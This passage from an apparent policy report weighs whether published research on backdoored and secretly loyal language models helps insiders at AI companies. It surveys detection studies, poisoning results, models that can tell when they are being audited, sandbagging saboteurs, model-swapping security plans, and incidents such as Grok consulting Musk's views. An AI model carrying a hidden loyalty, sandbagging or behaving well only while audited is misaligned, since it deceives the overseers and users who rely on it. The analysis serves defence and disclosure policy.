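Some scanners need no reference model. In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published *Lazare, veni foras*, which describes an attack that edits a model's weights directly and scanners for it that AI agents had built. The paper reports that the scanners flagged 91.4% of edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. Their usefulness depends on how many models need checking. If ten out of 10,000 models on a public website carried such an edit, the scanners would flag about nine of them, along with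 about 970 clean models. A company checking a single flagship model can easily accept a one-in-ten chance of a needless investigation. Building the scanners required knowledge of the attack, but Microsoft could have built them without publishing either the attack or the scanners.

After a scanner flags a model as suspicious, an auditor still has to find out what is wrong with it. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, trained a few hundred backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion weights, and tried to recover the triggers. They assumed a defender who has the weights and knows what the attacker wants the model to do, but has no training data. It was easy to tell that something about these models was odd, but hard to recover the trigger. Their best method recovered it 42% of the time, and two others never did. Those two methods did find inputs that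 produced the bad behaviour, but these were general ways around the model's safeguards rather than the planted trigger.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which appears to describe the same set of models, concludes that no technique reliably exposed the backdoors. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers that depend on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They could work out the trigger in models with toy backdoors, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

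Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing its purpose, because ordinary models have many harmless behaviours that work the same way. For example, a model that switches to Spanish when asked also has a trigger and a response. To find a secret loyalty, an auditor therefore needs at least a guess about the principal, which is more feasible if Banerjee's short list of plausible principals is about right.

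### Running the attacker's procedure to learn its traces

Experiments with backdoors give some support to Banerjee's weak claim that defenders could run an attacker's procedure themselves and search other models for the traces it leaves.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) used a second backdoor to remove an unknown one. The defender plants this second backdoor, the dummy, with a trigger of their choice, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. If both backdoors work through the same internal mechanism, this training also weakens the unknown one.

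The researchers measured how each trigger changed the model's activations on average and compared the directions of these changes. A similarity of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. In the middle and later layers, backdoors of the same type scored 0.8 to 1.0, and those of different types mostly scored 0.6 to 0.8. Some of this similarity may be because all of these backdoors led to the same kind of answer.

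Before the removal, the unknown backdoors made three models with 7 or 8 billion weights comply with 55–93% of harmful requests. Afterwards, the models complied with 0–7%. The Llama model still complied with 24–88% after ordinary safety fine-tuning. The removal left the quality of other answers about the same in two of the models and lowered it somewhat in the third. But a dummy that made the model insult people did not reliably remove a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests, so the defender has to guess what the attacker wanted the backdoor to do.

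Other defences also start from known attacks. *Plato's Form* (2026) describes a service that simulates published attacks once, stores the changes they make to a model, and uses these to clean other models with the same architecture. A Russian news report, *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"; Antipov, 2026), describes a method that plants several backdoors in copies of a suspect model and looks for internal components that all of these backdoors affect. The defender then suppresses these components and briefly retrains the model, without needing the trigger or a clean copy.

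Released data can be useful in the same way. The datasets released earlier in 2026 with *Phantom Transfer* pass a trait to a model through innocuous-looking training examples. In November, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda used the poisoned datasets and their clean counterparts in *GhostBusters* to develop a method for identifying the trait without knowing in advance what to look for. Of all the results here, this one depends most directly on a released attack. The three researchers could perhaps have made such data themselves from a description of the attack, but if the attack had stayed secret, they would not have had the data or a reason to want it.

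None of these experiments involved a secret loyalty, and Banerjee's idea could fail in several ways when applied to one. Most obviously, the insider might use a different training procedure. In *AuditBench*, changing how a model learned its behaviour made the best tools nearly useless, so a signature may come from one training method rather than from loyalty itself.

An insider may also adapt to the defenders' test unless the company keeps the test's details secret. Iwahana and colleagues did not try their defence against an attacker who knew about it. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might use their results to avoid the features that defenders monitor.

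Traces of a planted loyalty in a model with 8 billion weights might look quite different in a frontier model. Only the company that owns a frontier model can plant a test loyalty in it, so customers and regulators can't run this experiment unless the company cooperates. Defenders also need many clean models with similar training for comparison. Otherwise, their test may detect recent fine-tuning instead of a secret loyalty and flag every recently fine-tuned model.

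If a company rehearses published procedures, though, publication makes them riskier for an insider to use. Unlike an engineer who invents a method, one who copies it from a paper leaves traces that the security team may already have on file. This helps most against ordinary engineers, who gain the most from reading the paper, provided they copy it fairly closely. No company is known to have done such a rehearsal for secret loyalties.

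### Whether a careful insider would be harder to find

Nearly all these methods have succeeded only on models that researchers built quickly and cheaply. A careful insider with more time, better data and a much larger model might leave far fewer traces. If so, a detector with a good record on research models could make a company more confident than it should be.

A good deal of evidence supports this objection. Sheshadri and colleagues point to earlier work showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, which may make their own models easier to audit. Hughes and colleagues found that crude backdoors did wider damage. Scores on a test of truthfulness shifted by up to ten percentage points, and many of the models became easier to talk into harmful answers even without the trigger. They doubt that any company would put such a model into production.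 Damage like this could help an auditor detect a clumsy attack, but an auditor would need other evidence to catch an insider who avoided causing it.

Real use also differs from an audit in ways that a model might recognise. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how easily Petri's conversations can be distinguished from genuine ones in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. On a scale where higher is more realistic, audits scored 4.6%, and giving Petri real instructions, tools and program code raised this to 32.8%. A secretly loyal model that can tell when it is being audited does not need a password, because it can behave well until the audit is over.

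Hidden behaviour can also be harder to find in research models than in real ones. The honest models in the sandbagging game had habits chosen to confuse the auditors, which ordinary products don't have. The benign models in Anthropic's sabotage test misbehaved more than the company's released ones, and Treutlein and colleagues say all three saboteurs would have stood out immediately against a normal Claude. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbaggers directly. They consider this a fair imitation of a malicious developer, and think the result may be harder to detect than a failing that arises by accident.

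An insider who adds a loyalty near the end of development would probably also use narrow fine-tuning, which leaves traces. A loyalty mixed in from the beginning might leave fewer traces, but it has to survive all the later training. The objection is therefore strongest for an insider who controls training for months, such as a senior technical leader or an executive with a capable AI system, and weaker for an engineer with a few days of unsupervised access.

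If a method can't find a crude backdoor in a small research model, there is little reason to expect it to find a subtle loyalty in a large one, so the negative results here probably apply to large models too. It is harder to generalize from the positive results. For example, the dummy backdoor cut attacks to 7% or less, but only against attackers who had never heard of it and whose aim the defender already knew.

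## Threat assessments and incidents: what insiders can do without the papers

A published attack helps an insider only if it supplies something the insider's job doesn't. People at a frontier AI company already have training systems, expert colleagues and AI models that can do research.

### What insiders already have

Access alone gives insiders a large advantage over outsiders. Outsiders can try to poison pre-training data, because much of it comes from the public internet, but they can't control whether the poisoned text gets past the company's filters or affects the model as intended. Most of the data for later training comes from private sources, so *AI Integrity* concludes that poisoning it mostly requires an insider. It adds that companies may check this data less carefully, because they expect attacks from the internet and underestimate the threat from their own staff.

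Insiders may also be able to look up how their company's filters and audits work. No paper contains this information, and it is probably more useful to an attacker than anything published. Lamerton and Roger report which general kinds of audit missed the loyalty they planted, but an insider needs to know which tests their own company runs and who reads the results.

Some insiders work alongside the people who wrote the papers. Anthropic's staff trained the original sleeper agents, the model in the first auditing game and the three saboteurs. An engineer there could ask them about failed runs and other details that papers tend to leave out. Such details matter, since people who tried to repeat the *Sleeper Agents* experiment found that seemingly minor choices decided whether a backdoor survived. Withholding such a paper keeps the method from people at other companies but does much less to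 keep it from the authors' colleagues. At a company that does little research of this kind, an insider has nobody to ask and depends more on what others publish.

Asking a colleague is risky for an insider, because the colleague may remember the conversation. Anyone can read a public paper without drawing attention. Publication may therefore help an insider who could have learned the same things at work only by arousing suspicion.

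Insiders may also have access to AI models that refuse fewer requests. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" at AI companies. Without those safeguards, a model that would refuse to help a customer plant a backdoor might help an employee do it.

### Whom the threat assessments worry about

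*AI Integrity* profiles four kinds of attacker who might tamper with a frontier model. Its ratings cover sabotage and simple backdoors as well as secret loyalties.

| Attacker | How likely | Main ways in | What holds them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation-states | Most likely | Hacking, recruiting staff, compromising suppliers | Diplomatic costs and retaliation |
| Insiders | Moderately likely | Their own legitimate access | Prosecution |
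| Terrorist organisations | Moderately likely to try, but less likely than states to succeed | Poisoning public datasets | Small budgets, limited skills and retaliation |
| Misaligned AI agents | No rating, since current models probably can't do it | Access they receive for their work | Retraining or withdrawal |

States rank first among the threats because they have the motive, the money and a record of attacking targets such as industrial control systems. Insiders face severe legal penalties, but those who act are more likely to succeed because they know the systems. The two groups overlap, since an intelligence service can recruit an employee. Ordinary criminals are not listed because they can make more money from ransomware and stolen model weights than from a subtly altered model.

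Executives get special attention because, if AI capabilities suddenly jumped, a chief executive might face an unprecedented temptation to make the new systems personally loyal, and could often override the security controls meant to prevent it. *AI Integrity* cites Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as precedents. Volkswagen is the closest parallel, because its cars had software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. These cases show that a company's leaders can preside over a serious deception for years, but they can't be used to estimate how often the leaders of AI companies would attempt one. The ratings in the table are also judgements and don't include probabilities.

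Banerjee's 25 or so high-priority principals are senior officials and AI executives, most of whom would presumably never read a machine-learning paper. Publication matters mainly for the technical insiders on his longer list, who number up to 2,000, and for the people or AI systems that do the high-priority principals' technical work.

### When an AI system supplies the skill

Banerjee expects attackers to give that work to automated AI researchers. He also expects them to wait until AI systems can do AI research, because he thinks a secretly loyal model first becomes really dangerous when it can train its successors. By then, the company will have AI systems on its own servers that are capable of helping the attackers.

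Companies have moved quickly in this direction. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects figures that AI companies have disclosed about their internal use of agents. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. In November, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. People still set the overall direction and made the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model.

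These figures make it less plausible that insiders' lack of technical skill will protect companies for long. An employee who would once have needed months to understand a paper and write the code might only need to describe the goal to an agent. However, none of the figures measures whether an agent could plant a secret loyalty, or whether it would agree to.

A person who orders an AI system to do the work may learn nothing from a paper, and might not even know it exists, while the system uses it to carry out the task. A system that can search the literature can combine a dozen papers and fill in steps they leave out. Vague descriptions of a method would therefore protect less against such a system than against a human reader, and released code and data would save a capable system less work than they save a person. Even a system that could devise a method itself might avoid some failed experiments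 by reading the paper.

Banerjee suggests that defenders could monitor what people ask of AI systems, because an attacker has to tell the system what to do, probably in ordinary language and specifically enough to direct the work. These requests should stay readable even when the systems' work becomes too complex to follow.

The scale of the work makes this attractive. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, or one or two in every thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million records a week. People read about 50 of them. If 2,000 technical insiders each sent 100 messages a day, they would send 1.4 million in a seven-day week, which is too many for people to read but far fewer than the agents' records.

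However, at a company that does this research, an alignment researcher might legitimately ask for a secretly loyal model to use in an experiment, so a monitor would need to know which projects the company had approved. An executive might also be able to exempt their own conversations from monitoring.

### Why access may matter more than knowledge

Even a perfectly designed loyal model is useless to an attacker unless other people use it. An engineer can experiment on a private copy, but still has to get the altered version into the company's main product or its internal research. Davidson's January 2026 note for Forethought describes three levels of security against this, which he calls Plans A, B and C.

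| | Audits the trained model | Prevents anyone from swapping the deployed model or its prompt | Keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Plan B** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Plan C** | Yes | No | No |

Davidson suspected that frontier companies were at Plan C, the weakest level, but he had not based this on an inspection, and companies may have improved since. If he was right, the easiest attack involves no data poisoning. Someone could replace a widely used model with an unaudited one that they had openly trained or instructed to be loyal.

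Research on hidden behaviour does little to help or hinder that attack. The insider doesn't need a loyalty that can withstand an audit, because the audit was done on a different model. For the same reason, a better audit doesn't help the company. Davidson calls this purely an information security problem and would devote only about 5% of additional research effort to it, mostly to show companies why they should move to a better plan. He would put about 55% into Plan B and 40% into Plan A.

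When a company prevents swapping, an insider has to get a loyalty past the company's audits, and under Plan A past a check of the training data too. Papers that show which tests fail then become more useful to the insider. Better security should reduce the total danger but make more of the remaining danger depend on what insiders know. Davidson thinks companies will more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time such attacks could be catastrophic, because AI systems will have sped up the engineering.

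Some invented numbers show when access is the binding constraint. Let *a* be the chance that an insider gets the opportunity to alter a model that people will use, and *s* the chance that they then have the skill to install a working loyalty. If the two are independent, the overall chance of success is

*p* = *a* × *s*.

For an engineer with *a* = 0.05 and *s* = 0.5, *p* is 0.025. The best imaginable paper would raise *s* to 1 and *p* to 0.05. But if the company reduces *a* to 0.01, the engineer's chance is 0.01 even with that paper, which is less than half the original 0.025.

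An executive might have *a* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.1, where *s* is the skill of whoever is helping them. Their chance is 0.05, and the same perfect paper would raise it to 0.5. This person is limited by lack of knowledge, at least until an AI system supplies it. Access controls would help too, but only if they work against someone at the top of the company.

### Safeguards that limit access

To guard against swapping, a company can compute a short fingerprint, or hash, of the model it has approved and regularly compare it with that of the model customers are using. Any change to the weights changes the fingerprint, so the comparison would reveal even the backdoor described in Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), which requires editing fewer than ten neurons. It couldn't show what the edit does, or reveal a loyalty that was already in the approved version.

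This check doesn't work during training, because the weights change constantly. *AI Integrity* suggests making training runs exactly repeatable, so that an auditor could run one again and compare the results. A company could also save the model's state and the data used at every step, but this would take an enormous amount of storage. Both ideas need more research.

Tracking training data would close a gap in Lamerton and Roger's most successful check, data monitoring, which helps only if the model trains on the same data that the monitor saw. Write-once storage can prevent someone from quietly changing a dataset afterwards, and a log of every filter and edit lets investigators trace a suspicious example to its source. For AI-generated data, the log should also identify the model that produced it, since one model can pass a trait to another through examples that look harmless.

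*AI Integrity* also recommends that several people approve any change to a dataset, a data filter or a deployed model. An engineer who could have acted alone would then need to deceive colleagues or recruit one. Companies can divide knowledge of the filters among teams so that few people understand the whole system, though this slows the work and gives those few people more power. Companies can also occasionally add known bad examples to the data to check that nobody has disabled the filters.

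Many of these measures slow down the people who use them, which is one reason companies haven't adopted them widely. More automation could also weaken them. Pistillo and colleagues quote a company's admission that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Requiring two people to approve a change gives little protection if neither understands it, or if both leave the decision to the same AI reviewer.

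Executives remain the hardest insiders to guard against. Approval from three people is a weak check on a chief executive if all three report to them. Logs are more useful, provided that people outside the company can read them and nobody inside can alter them.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

Within days of Grok 4's release on 9 July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's views before answering a political question. *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (The Star, 2025) reports that this surprised some experts. In *Grok*, the software developer Willison (2025) describes asking the chatbot which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and requesting a one-word answer. Grok searched for Musk's posts on the subject, wrote that his stance "could provide context, given his influence", and answered "Israel".

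Other details suggest that this was an accident, although it would look suspicious to anyone looking for a secret loyalty. Grok showed the search in its visible reasoning. Its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, did not mention Musk and told it to consult sources representing all sides. The behaviour was also inconsistent. For another user, Grok looked for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, Grok ignored the request for a single word and compared arguments from both sides.

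Willison's best guess was that the model searched for Musk's views when asked for its own because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave much the same explanation four days later. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the company added an instruction to answer from independent analysis rather than from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The company had also promised to fix the model itself.

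xAI's explanation alone would not be conclusive, because Musk owns the company and would have benefited. xAI had not published the technical documentation that other developers usually provide, so outsiders knew little about how it trained Grok. But Willison reached his explanation before xAI gave its own, and his fits the inconsistent behaviour better than a deliberate plan does. Someone who wanted a model to promote Musk's views covertly would probably not have let its output show that it was looking them up.

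A later experiment makes an accidental origin more plausible. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models from different laboratories as AI agents reporting to a human supervisor. The models acted in the supervisor's personal interest, even at the expense of the organisation they worked for. The study attributes this to the reporting relationship, so nobody had to train the models to be loyal to that person.

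Auditors therefore can't treat favouritism as proof of a plot. If a model favours its maker's chief executive, someone may have planted that loyalty, or the model may have inferred whom to please. Auditors are more likely to learn whether anyone intended the favouritism from training records and access logs than from the model's answers.

### What insiders have reportedly done

The known cases closest to an insider planting a loyalty also involve Grok. In February 2025, the chatbot had instructions to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. Newsday reports that xAI blamed its staff and a co-founder attributed the change to an employee. In May, Grok began bringing up theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that someone made an "unauthorized modification" and circumvented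 its review process for prompt changes.

The February change protected two particular people, so it resembles a secret loyalty. But it was an instruction to a finished model rather than a trained disposition, and there is no public evidence that either man asked for it. Someone with access can write such an instruction in plain English without knowing anything about backdoors. The May incident fits Davidson's suspicion that security is weak, at least at one company, because his Plan B would require xAI to prevent unauthorised changes to the prompt. xAI responded by publishing its prompts and promising that employees would no longer be able to change them without review.

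Another insider allegedly interfered with training itself. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern surnamed Tian in August 2024 and later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company claimed he had tampered with a model training project in June and July because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. ByteDance said the damage was limited to one research project. Fortune (2024) reported rumours on Chinese social media of up to $10 million in damage. Tian denied wrongdoing and blamed another intern, according to Marketing-Interactive.

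If ByteDance's account is right, someone junior at a large company disrupted training over two months, which supports the worry about junior staff raised in *AI Integrity*. However, sabotage is much easier than planting a loyalty, because a saboteur only has to make the model worse. Planting a loyalty means changing the model's behaviour in one particular way while keeping it working well.

*AI Integrity* reports that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1, a widely used Chinese model, by placing text in public code repositories that its developer used for training. The backdoor let users get around the model's safeguards. It did not make the model loyal to anyone, but the case shows that one person without inside access has poisoned a real product.

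Other alarming headlines describe research. Microsoft built a backdoor in a handful of neurons as a demonstration, and reported that frontier AI agents could detect the change. Two days later, colleagues of the team that built it published *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how poisoned datasets and models could make coding agents run an attacker's code. Neither is evidence that a criminal or an insider has done the same.

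### What the absence of a confirmed case means

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an insider training a secret loyalty into a deployed AI model, and no one in the incidents above is known to have used published backdoor research. Its use elsewhere is harder to rule out, because incident reports seldom show what the culprit had read.

Banerjee warns of survivorship bias in the record of sabotage, because nobody hears about the most successful operations. Victims don't like to admit that their systems were compromised, and attackers have no reason to advertise. This applies even more strongly to secret loyalties, which are useful only while they stay secret.

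The lack of known cases is therefore informative only to the extent that a real one would have become public. Suppose each planted loyalty had a 10% chance of becoming public by now. If there were five, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the lack of known cases would be weak evidence. With twenty, the chance would be 12%. If each had an 80% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of five would be about 0.03%. Nobody knows the real probability, but it must be higher for clumsy attempts than for careful ones. Users noticed Grok's deference to Musk within two days, so a similarly obvious loyalty in another popular chatbot would probably have been noticed too.

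The record is better evidence that the papers did not soon lead to a wave of crude attacks. *Sleeper Agents* has been public since January 2024, and no such wave is visible. That could be because the papers give insiders little help, because access controls or the fear of prosecution have stopped people, or because few insiders wanted to try. The incidents don't show which of these explanations is right.

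Potential attackers may also have had little reason to act yet. *AI Integrity* judged that models lacked the abilities to scheme on anyone's behalf, though they might soon acquire them. If Banerjee is right that a rational attacker waits until AI systems can train their own successors, there should be few serious attempts before then, however useful the papers are. A lack of incidents up to 2026 would then be weak evidence that there will be none in 2027 or 2028. Pistillo and colleagues report that some frontier companies expect to have fully automated their research by then.

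## What authors have released, withheld and said about the risk

Nobody involved in the recorded incidents is known to have used published backdoor research, so those incidents can't show how much it would help an insider. The papers can still show what material an insider could use. Their authors decided how much of the training method to describe, whether to release code, data and trained models, and whether to discuss misuse.

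### What three papers made public

Three of the papers discussed so far reflect different choices about what to release, what to withhold and what to say about the risk: the October 2025 study of poisoned documents, the May 2026 experiment with secretly loyal models, and the June 2026 work on features that different backdoors share.

| | Souly and colleagues | Lamerton and Roger | Mahmoud and colleagues |
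|---|---|---|---|
| **Training method** | Full description | Full description | Details in an appendix, with references to public attacks |
| **Code** | Withheld | No release announced in the main text | Analysis code released |
| **Poisoned data** | Withheld | No release announced in the main text | Withheld |
| **Trained models** | Ethics statement covers only code and data | Authors encourage others to use them | Withheld |
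| **Risk of misuse** | Discussed, with reasons for publishing | No discussion in the main text | Discussed |

Three papers are too few to show what is normal in this field, and they weren't chosen at random. Some other groups have released more. Sheshadri and colleagues released all 56 of their *AuditBench* models, the poisoned datasets from *Phantom Transfer* are public, and xero91 put ten small secretly loyal models online.

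All three papers in the table explain how the researchers trained their models. Anything they withheld was code, data or models, which mostly save labour. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework suggests that withholding them protects against weak programmers, since strong ones can rewrite the code from the description. Engineers at frontier AI companies are strong programmers. For the poisoning study, they would have little to rewrite, because Anthropic explained on its website, in three short steps, how the team made each poisoned document.

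### Anthropic's reasons, applied to an insider

Anthropic ended that web page by defending its decision to publish the result. It accepted that the news might encourage people to try such attacks, but argued that the benefits were greater. The company seems to have had outsiders in mind, and some of its reasons apply differently when the attacker works there.

Anthropic called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples before the defender inspects anything. The defender can then inspect both the dataset and the model trained on it, using whatever is known about attacks by that time. Telling defenders that attacks are practical gives them a reason to make these inspections.

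This fairly describes someone who plants text on a website and waits. But an insider may already know which filters and audits the company uses, and can hold off until the poisoned data would pass them. If the insider can also add data after the inspection, or change the inspection, the defender has committed first.

The company can regain some of the advantage by keeping a record of its training data that nobody can alter, because an insider can't prepare for tests that haven't been invented yet. Suppose, as an illustration, that one new test appears each year and that each has an independent 20% chance of exposing a given set of poisoned examples. If the company runs every new test on its stored data, it has a 1 − 0.8³ chance, or 49%, of finding the examples within three years, even if they passed every test available at the start. That could be too late if the model has helped to train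 its successors in the meantime.

Anthropic's next reason was that defenders should not be "caught unaware of attacks they thought were impossible". In particular, they need defences that still work when the dataset grows but the number of poisoned documents stays the same. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which took part in the study, similarly said it wanted to raise awareness and spur others to protect their models.

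This reason is strongest when the attacker is an insider. A few hundred documents are easy to overlook whoever put them there. The warning may not have needed to be public, since only a few companies train frontier models and Anthropic could have told them privately. But publication also informs people outside those companies. A government buying a model can't read the training data, but it can ask the supplier how it would notice 250 bad documents among many millions. That question is most useful when the suspect is an executive, who could tell the company's own security team to drop the matter.

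Anthropic also thought the result "somewhat less useful for attackers", because the number of documents had never been their main difficulty. Their difficulty was getting text they controlled into a company's training data at all. Anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned web page, it pointed out, could always make the page bigger. (The experiments didn't test this. They scattered separate documents at random through the training text, and one very long page might have a different effect.)

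This argument does not hold for an insider. An engineer who prepares training data already has access, and fewer documents are easier to hide from colleagues, so the finding is more useful to this engineer than to the outsider Anthropic described. Forethought counts AI company employees among the people who might carry out a catastrophic poisoning attack. Other attackers may also gain access before long. Banerjee, in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, expects several states to have covert insiders at the frontier companies by the time AI research is automated.

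Finally, Anthropic said that attackers have further problems to solve, such as making a backdoor resist later training and any defences aimed at it. Insiders face these problems too, although they may be able to test the finished model and try again.

In the paper's ethics statement, Souly and colleagues make a somewhat different case. They leave out the argument about access and put more weight on what the study didn't do. They write that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, since none of their backdoors had to survive realistic later training. They add that other researchers had already published attacks of this kind and argued that poisoning pre-training data was practical. They also say that they are not releasing code or data that might help an attacker.

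Defending a paper by pointing to what it leaves out becomes less convincing as others publish the missing parts. Souly and colleagues suggested that future work might study more complex backdoors, such as ones that make an AI agent take harmful actions. In 2026, Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor of that type during pre-training and found that it survived later clean training. Neither paper contains a complete attack on a frontier model, but an insider can read both. Shevlane and Dafoe had this sort of accumulation in mind when they advised researchers to assess a whole line of work.

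Publishing the poisoning result still looks defensible, mainly because the planted behaviour was so trivial. The result shows an insider that a few hundred documents can teach a model to produce gibberish, but not how many it would take to teach a loyalty. The one published attempt to teach a loyalty used fine-tuning and needed far more than a few hundred examples.

### The exchange under the research agenda

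Kwon and nine co-authors, including Lamerton, Roger, Banerjee and Davidson, posted *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* on 13 May 2026. One of the ten, who was not speaking for the others, agreed with a reader that the work was dual use and suggested keeping the training method private.

This author thought it was good, and arguably necessary, to build prototypes of secret loyalties to study what motivates models, but "bad to explain how to make secretly loyal models". The author wanted defences to be mature before real attacks arrived and knew of no better way to achieve this than testing them against artificial attacks, to which the reader replied "Fair enough."

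The comment leaves open whether researchers should share the models themselves with others. The agenda calls for sharing them but doesn't specify which disclosure standards should apply.

Lamerton and Roger, two of the ten, had already made a different choice. They conceal the name of the politician their models serve and redact identifying and harmful passages from the example conversations. They also name their training technique, give its main settings, and describe what the training data contained and which AI models wrote it. Their appendix includes the instructions for Petri and the AI judges.

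The redactions are sensible because they protect a real person from association with the experiment and keep advice on political violence out of a research paper. But they don't withhold anything an insider needs to plant a loyalty. An insider already has a principal in mind, and would want the model to do something more useful for that principal than incite strangers. The comment under the agenda recommends withholding the training method, which Lamerton and Roger published.

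Both approaches appear in the same comment thread. When another reader asked whether it was possible to "brainwash" an AI agent into changing its loyalty, the reply was that this probably could be done, at least in the near term, with a link to Lamerton and Roger's paper as an example. That paper contains the kind of explanation that the earlier commenter wanted to leave out.

Mahmoud and colleagues released the code for finding and evaluating the shared features but withheld the backdoored models and poisoned datasets. Attackers could learn from the work which features to avoid, but the researchers argue in their ethics statement that all the attacks they studied were already public and that their contribution is mainly defensive. They add that others can repeat the work from the cited attacks and the training details in the appendix.

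Withholding the models makes sense if the worry is that someone will pass off a backdoored model as clean on a public website. But insiders have no use for a small research model with a well-known backdoor. The analysis code is more useful to them, because they could use it to check whether their own backdoor disturbs the features that a defender might be watching. The statement about withholding models and data is therefore a poor guide to how much the paper helps an insider. Releasing the code was probably still right, since defenders can't easily watch those features without it.

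### Blog posts, a hackathon and a training programme

This knowledge also spreads outside research papers. Between 12 and 26 February 2026, Kwon published five blog posts on secret loyalties and data poisoning. Judging by their titles, three are about what might make an attack easier. A blog post doesn't have to pass peer review or include an ethics statement, and it can reach the same readers months before a paper does.

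The agenda compiles separately published results that an attacker might combine, and describes a weakness in each of four layers of defence. An insider could have assembled the same list from the literature, but would have had to know what to look for. The list saves a company's security team the same work, and the team can apply it in more places.

The hackathon that Apart Research ran from 24 to 26 July 2026 came close to the comment's proposal. Apart and Formation Research, Lamerton's organisation, gave participants small models that already had a loyalty to an undisclosed principal. Participants in the auditing track could work on these models without knowing how they had been trained. One participant, who approached the problem as a hunt for an insider threat, built a three-stage audit and published the code. The supplied model denied having a hidden loyalty when questioned directly,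 but it treated a target company more leniently than a control company in otherwise identical scenarios. The result comes from a single model, and a model without the loyalty training might have favoured the same company. Still, it shows that a newcomer can do defensive work with a finished model and no training recipe.

Other tracks at the same event asked participants to build new secretly loyal models or to test ways of installing a loyalty under controlled conditions. People doing that work have to learn the method or invent one, so an organiser running those tracks can't keep the method from everyone who takes part.

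The same goes for the research stream that Lamerton and Kwon offer at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Some of its projects stress-test detection and mitigation. Others build model organisms, partly to find out how somebody could install a loyalty without human overseers noticing. Fellows get one to two hours of individual supervision a week. Applicants should have experience in machine-learning research, skill with coding agents, and an ability to think like both an attacker and an auditor, according to the stream's description. It doesn't mention checks on applicants' trustworthiness or rules about what fellows may publish, though MATS may have both.

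Supervision of this kind passes on details that papers tend to omit, such as which training runs failed and why. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, new knowledge most affects people with roughly the fellows' skills, and some fellows may later work for AI companies. But there are few fellows, and the organisers know who they are. Someone planning to misuse the training has to apply under their own name and spend weeks discussing it with people who study this threat, whereas they could read a paper anonymously. Of these channels, the programme probably teaches each person the most, but a bad actor would also run the greatest risk of detection there.

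### What withholding costs

If Lamerton and Roger had followed the comment's advice and released their models and findings without explaining the training, other researchers could still have repeated the audits and tried the white-box methods that the paper recommends as a next step. They could also have tested the quality of the audits by using more varied prompts. Each of the fixed techniques used only ten handwritten prompts, with three answers to each, whereas in *AuditBench* such techniques worked much better with a large variety of prompts.

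Without the method, however, readers couldn't check the finding that the loyalty needed far more examples than a simple backdoor. They couldn't try to install the loyalty with fewer examples, or find out whether some quirk of the data had made it slow to learn. A company needs accurate numbers to decide how closely to watch its training data.

The history of *Sleeper Agents* shows why outside checks matter. If Anthropic had kept the method secret, other researchers couldn't have tried it on Llama models, and the finding that larger models retain backdoors better might have gone unchallenged. The disagreement has been hard to resolve because Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its Claude models, so outsiders can't tell whether the difference comes from the models or the training.

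Success in *AuditBench* depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. If training methods are kept secret, a laboratory that develops a detector on a handful of released models could therefore also build one that recognises a training procedure but misses the loyalty. Without the methods, the laboratory couldn't train variations of the models to reveal the mistake.

Peer review can partly make up for withholding details, because authors can show reviewers material they don't publish. But reviewers seldom repeat experiments, and reading a confidential description of one can't replace running it.

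The poisoning study suggests a better compromise. Souly and colleagues kept their code and data private, but readers don't have to take one company's word for the result. Staff from UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute worked on the study alongside Anthropic's, and a UK AISI researcher designed and ran most of the smaller experiments. Outsiders can repeat these from the description because they used open models. Some started from Pythia, whose developers publish their code and intermediate versions, and others used a Llama model. The main experiment trained 72 models from scratch, which few outsiders could afford to do even with the code. Withholding the code therefore hindered other researchers little, and it probably wouldn't hinder a capable attacker much either.

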